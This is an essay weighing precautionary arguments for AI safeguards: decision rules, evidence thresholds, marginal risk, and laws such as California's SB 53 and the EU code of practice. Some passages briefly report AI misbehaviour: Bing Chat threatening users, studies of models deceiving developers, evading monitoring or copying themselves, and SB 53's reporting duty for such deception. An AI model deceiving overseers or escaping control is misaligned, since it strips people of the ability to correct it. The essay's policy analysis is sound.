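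In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the weak version of the principle a useful truism. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take any costly step against global warming until they were sure it was a problem.

The strong version requires the ban, and probably for ever, because by Herley's argument no developer could ever prove a model safe.

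### The risks of precaution

Sunstein's main objection is that the strong version "leads in no direction at all", because precautions create risks too. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from harmful drugs but delays useful ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. In 2001 the American government was considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would cost over $200 million a year and might save from five to about 112 lives, or roughly $2 million to $40 million per life. The head of the environmental agency also feared that the expense would close some water companies and drive their customers to private wells containing even more arsenic. A principle that forbids every activity without proof of safety would forbid both the old and new limits.

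The objection applies to both AI safeguards. A ban would delay any medical discoveries that new models might make. Even a filter can slow medical research, as the one on Fable 5 may have done. A company following the strong principle could therefore neither install the filter nor leave it out.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein attacks an unusual version of the principle. Most versions apply only to severe harms, and the possible harms of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. This is a good answer for the filter, since wrongly refusing some questions does much less harm than a trillion-dollar attack. It works less well for the ban, because a banned model might have helped stop a natural pandemic, so severe harm is possible either way.

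### When to guard against the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a middle position in 2006. He started from a rule called maximin, which says to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *‘We simply do not know’*, quotes his example. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B. But if the chance of being shot were one in ten million, many people would reasonably choose A, so Gardiner limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions, three of which he took from John Rawls:

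1. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that caution guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that they cannot accept.
4. The threat is realistic.

The filter meets these conditions fairly well. Estimates of the yearly chance of attack are guesses, the filter takes up about 1% of the company's computing budget, and an attack would be unacceptable to anyone. The threat is realistic enough to take seriously, although the laboratory trials gave mixed results. The ban fails the second condition. Sunstein points out that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate enormous gains in money, health and safety, which most people care about.

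Sunstein also suspects the argument is trivial, since anyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of disaster. The filter is a less trivial case because it costs real money, and a company that demanded a demonstration first would refuse to buy it. Gardiner's conditions let people who disagree about the probability agree on the purchase. But the conditions don't specify how large a cost is still "little", which is what people mostly dispute in practice. For example, Gardiner thought the cost of limiting climate change was manageable, while Sunstein thinks limiting it would cause serious hardship.

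People who apply the argument to AI can easily leave out the condition about cost. An article in Lawfare argues that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, even before anyone can measure the regulation's costs and benefits. Without the condition about cost, the argument supports the ban as much as the filter.

### Safeguards that may fail

Gardiner assumes in his example that caution works. An untested safeguard may not work, and following maximin then leads to strange choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and a chemical might save it, have no effect, or fail to save it and poison the animals that drink there. Under maximin, the chemical should be left out, because the worst outcome of adding it is a dead lake and poisoned animals.

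The same thing happens with the AI safeguards. The table gives the total cost in one year, in billions of dollars.

| | Attack comes, safeguard would stop it | No attack | Attack comes, safeguard would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Filter | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,000.01 |
| Ban | 50 | 50 | 1,050 |

The worst case is $10 million worse with the filter than without it, so maximin rules out the filter. It would also rule out any other safeguard that costs money and might fail completely, however cheap or promising.

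Some philosophers prefer a rule called minimax regret. An option's regret is the difference between its cost and the cost of the best option in the same circumstances, and the rule selects the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. A company that installs the filter can regret at most $10 million, while one that does nothing can regret almost $1 trillion, so the rule selects the filter. But it also selects the ban over doing nothing, even if the chance of an attack is one in a billion, because the ban's greatest regret is $50 billion and that of doing nothing is $950 billion.

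Under either rule, it is therefore still necessary to judge how likely the attack is and how well the safeguard works. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues that no single decision rule captures precaution and points instead to the varied practices of navigators.

### Losses large enough to justify anything

Multiplying by a probability has its own problem when losses have no upper limit, because a large enough loss can justify the ban at any probability above zero. Suppose someone says the attack might end civilisation and values that loss at $1 quintillion, a million times the earlier figure. The ban then breaks even at a yearly chance of about 1 in 18 million, and a higher valuation would lower that threshold further. Some defenders of precaution come close to accepting this, saying that probability hardly matters once a harm is large enough and scientifically plausible.

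Much then depends on what counts as plausible. Jeroen Hopster, of the University of Twente, writes that scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility and not a "far-fetched fantasy". A bare conjecture should not justify an expensive measure, because anyone can invent another conjecture that points the other way. For example, the banned model might have prevented a different quintillion-dollar catastrophe. An attack argued from a known weakness is harder to offset with an opposing conjecture, because other people can examine its mechanism.

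The objection matters much less for the filter, whose supporters have no need to imagine a loss above $1 trillion.

Governments sometimes set explicit limits on which risks they assess. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. The probability limit is reasonable for a trillion-dollar loss, since a risk just below it would cost $10 million a year on average. The two-year limit is harder to defend. Replacing encryption can take more than ten years, so a government that began when the danger was two years away could finish more than eight years too late.

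People can often agree on a range of probabilities even if they can't agree on a single number. Sunstein's 2024 article gives the example of a rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. A regulator should adopt it without knowing where in that range the benefits will fall. Similarly, if experts agree only that the yearly chance of the AI attack is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the filter is worthwhile and the ban isn't, whichever probability in that range is correct.

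A defender may also want to pay somewhat more than the decision rule allows. Most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. They buy insurance for the same reason. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this wish to avoid risk is a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown probabilities. A modest wish to avoid risk could justify the filter at a chance a little below 1 in 50,000, but not the ban, which costs much more.

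### What a high bar of evidence leaves out

Lawmakers face the same problem when they write rules for AI companies. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes from advanced models, and said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had urged him to reject it, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from such models.

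In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample of the dangers, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what they can measure, so they know more about a model's openly offensive statements than about its subtler biases.

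The risk of a rare disaster is even harder to judge from past records. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine safe flights are weak evidence because, at 95% confidence, they rule out only failure rates above about 28% per flight.

Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for evidence with earlier campaigns to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

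These cases are a good reason to ask who benefits when somebody demands more evidence. They are little evidence that warnings about AI are correct, because Casper and colleagues chose disputes in which the warnings turned out to be right. Writers on precaution also used nuclear power and genetically modified crops as examples of dangers to guard against, and Sunstein remarks that the examples now look badly out of date. The tobacco companies were also disputing studies of people who had already fallen ill, and nobody has comparable data on an AI catastrophe.

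### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues' main proposal does not depend on the history. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do with a model, from process rules, which govern how the developer does it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding of a danger can justify delaying a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules help people understand the danger.

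They list 15 goals for governments, such as requiring developers to register advanced models, let outsiders assess the risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the goals, while Britain and the United States met one each.

Voluntary reports are a poor substitute because a company has reasons not to write down what it finds. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a dangerous design can help an opponent in court. If every company must keep such records, a court can compare them, and a company that was careless may look worse than one that recorded its problems openly.

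This resembles paying for design reviews in models of staged investment, because it provides information before anyone suffers an attack. Casper and colleagues call the cost of registering too many models practically negligible, which is plausible if registration means filling in a form but less plausible if it requires a full outside assessment. Companies also can't report what they don't know, such as the gap in Anthropic's filters on its contractor platforms.

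### The case for a higher bar

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for requiring more evidence before imposing restrictions. They call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether it is zero and further research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning the risk that an AI system does great harm by pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They want governments to fund research into such risks before imposing restrictions because of them.

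They also reject estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can count past car accidents and poker players can calculate the odds, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither similar past events nor a precise model. Their forecasts therefore often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a serious problem for the ban, which is worthwhile only at probabilities above about 1 in 18. It is a smaller problem for the filter, because forecasts can differ a hundredfold and still all exceed the filter's threshold of 1 in 50,000.

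Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer measures that help whichever side turns out to be right, such as early warning systems, incident reports and legal protection for researchers. Casper and colleagues also list many of these. The two sides disagree much less about gathering evidence than about what a government may forbid in the meantime.

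In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan write that a measure needs a stronger justification if it rests on harms that have not happened, burdens people who did not cause them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild measure, but think that licences for new models, or limits on models whose weights anyone can download, would need far more justification.

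They give two examples of overreaction. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making instructions online. The American government also restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it, but it later dropped those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They point out that the internet survived a period when 15-year-olds could take down major websites. But nobody can undo deaths from a pandemic the way people restored those websites, so resilience against biological attacks has to include measures that stop an attack before it starts. One they suggest is better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI,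 and even if a rival released a comparable model without a filter.

### Marginal risk

Several advocates of requiring more evidence want regulators to consider marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools. Casper and colleagues quote the investor Martin Casado, who thinks governments should keep their current rules for computer systems until they understand this added risk.

Confusing the total chance of an attack with the chance the AI model adds can change a decision. Suppose the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar attack is 1 in 10,000 without the model and 1.2 in 10,000 with it. The model adds 1 in 50,000, so the filter only just breaks even. Someone who used the total chance instead would think the filter was worth six times its cost.

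However, measuring marginal risk takes time, and better models may be on sale before the results appear, as with the largest laboratory trial of novices. A regulator also has to measure risk against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2022, to notice a danger that grows in small steps.

### Matching the response to the evidence

Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues took a position between these two in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They want strong evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. In the meantime, they ask researchers and officials to list the risks, study the marginal risk of each, list possible responses, and write a blueprint that matches responses to conditions in society. They also support incident reporting, testing and a registry. Casper and colleagues criticise the article at length.

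Casper and colleagues say that these milestones are too vague for anyone to know when they have been reached, and that existing work already meets some of them. They also object that five of the 17 did not disclose ties to AI companies, including Meta. The article later acknowledged that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

The blueprint is the most useful of the four milestones because it would require officials to decide what evidence calls for which response before a particular company's product was at stake. If-then policies were supposed to do the same for companies. Sunstein suggested a simple version in 2003, in which weak evidence of harm might justify research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. But the steps should also depend on cost and possible loss. For example, a filter that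 costs 1% of a company's computing budget can be justified by much weaker evidence than a licence.

Such a scale works only if stronger evidence can arrive in time. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of whether AI systems might escape their developers' control. They asked whether each experiment measured what it was meant to, whether it covered the whole ability, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. Strategic deception had the most support, with seven assessments. The two studies of whether models can copy themselves and survive on their own pointed in opposite directions.

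No study in Uuk and colleagues' sample scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use. They warn that responsible researchers may never be able to run a realistic enough test of the most dangerous abilities. A regulator who required such a test would in effect be requiring the catastrophe to happen first. They advise regulators to expect less evidence for dangers of this kind than for simpler ones, but not to divert resources from better-established risks. Their sample probably favours striking results and covers only models released up to mid-2025, so the rating could be wrong in either direction for newer models.

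### The evidence dilemma in law

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a scientific review requested by governments, with more than 100 expert contributors, describes the problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI models improve quickly, while evidence about their dangers and about which safeguards work arrives slowly. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

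California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, mostly regulates process. It took effect in January 2026 and applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using over 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction or evade their developers' control, so companies have to plan for harms that have never occurred.

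Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Some of these incidents involve no injury. For example, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53 does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk. A company may change its thresholds as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have prevented Anthropic from changing its threshold for new weapons. The law does make it harder for a company to change its rules quietly or ignore them.

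The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires more of the companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and following the code is one way to show that they comply. Uuk and colleagues note that loss of control is one of the four risks the code requires companies to assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

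A company that signs the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must define levels of risk in advance, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and decide what it would accept at each. It must allow a margin for error in its tests. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it. Like the strong precautionary principle, this puts part of the burden of proof on the developer, but it requires an acceptable level of risk instead of proof of safety. The company still proposes that level itself, so how strict the requirement is depends largely on whether the EU's AI Office is willing to challenge a level that is too high.
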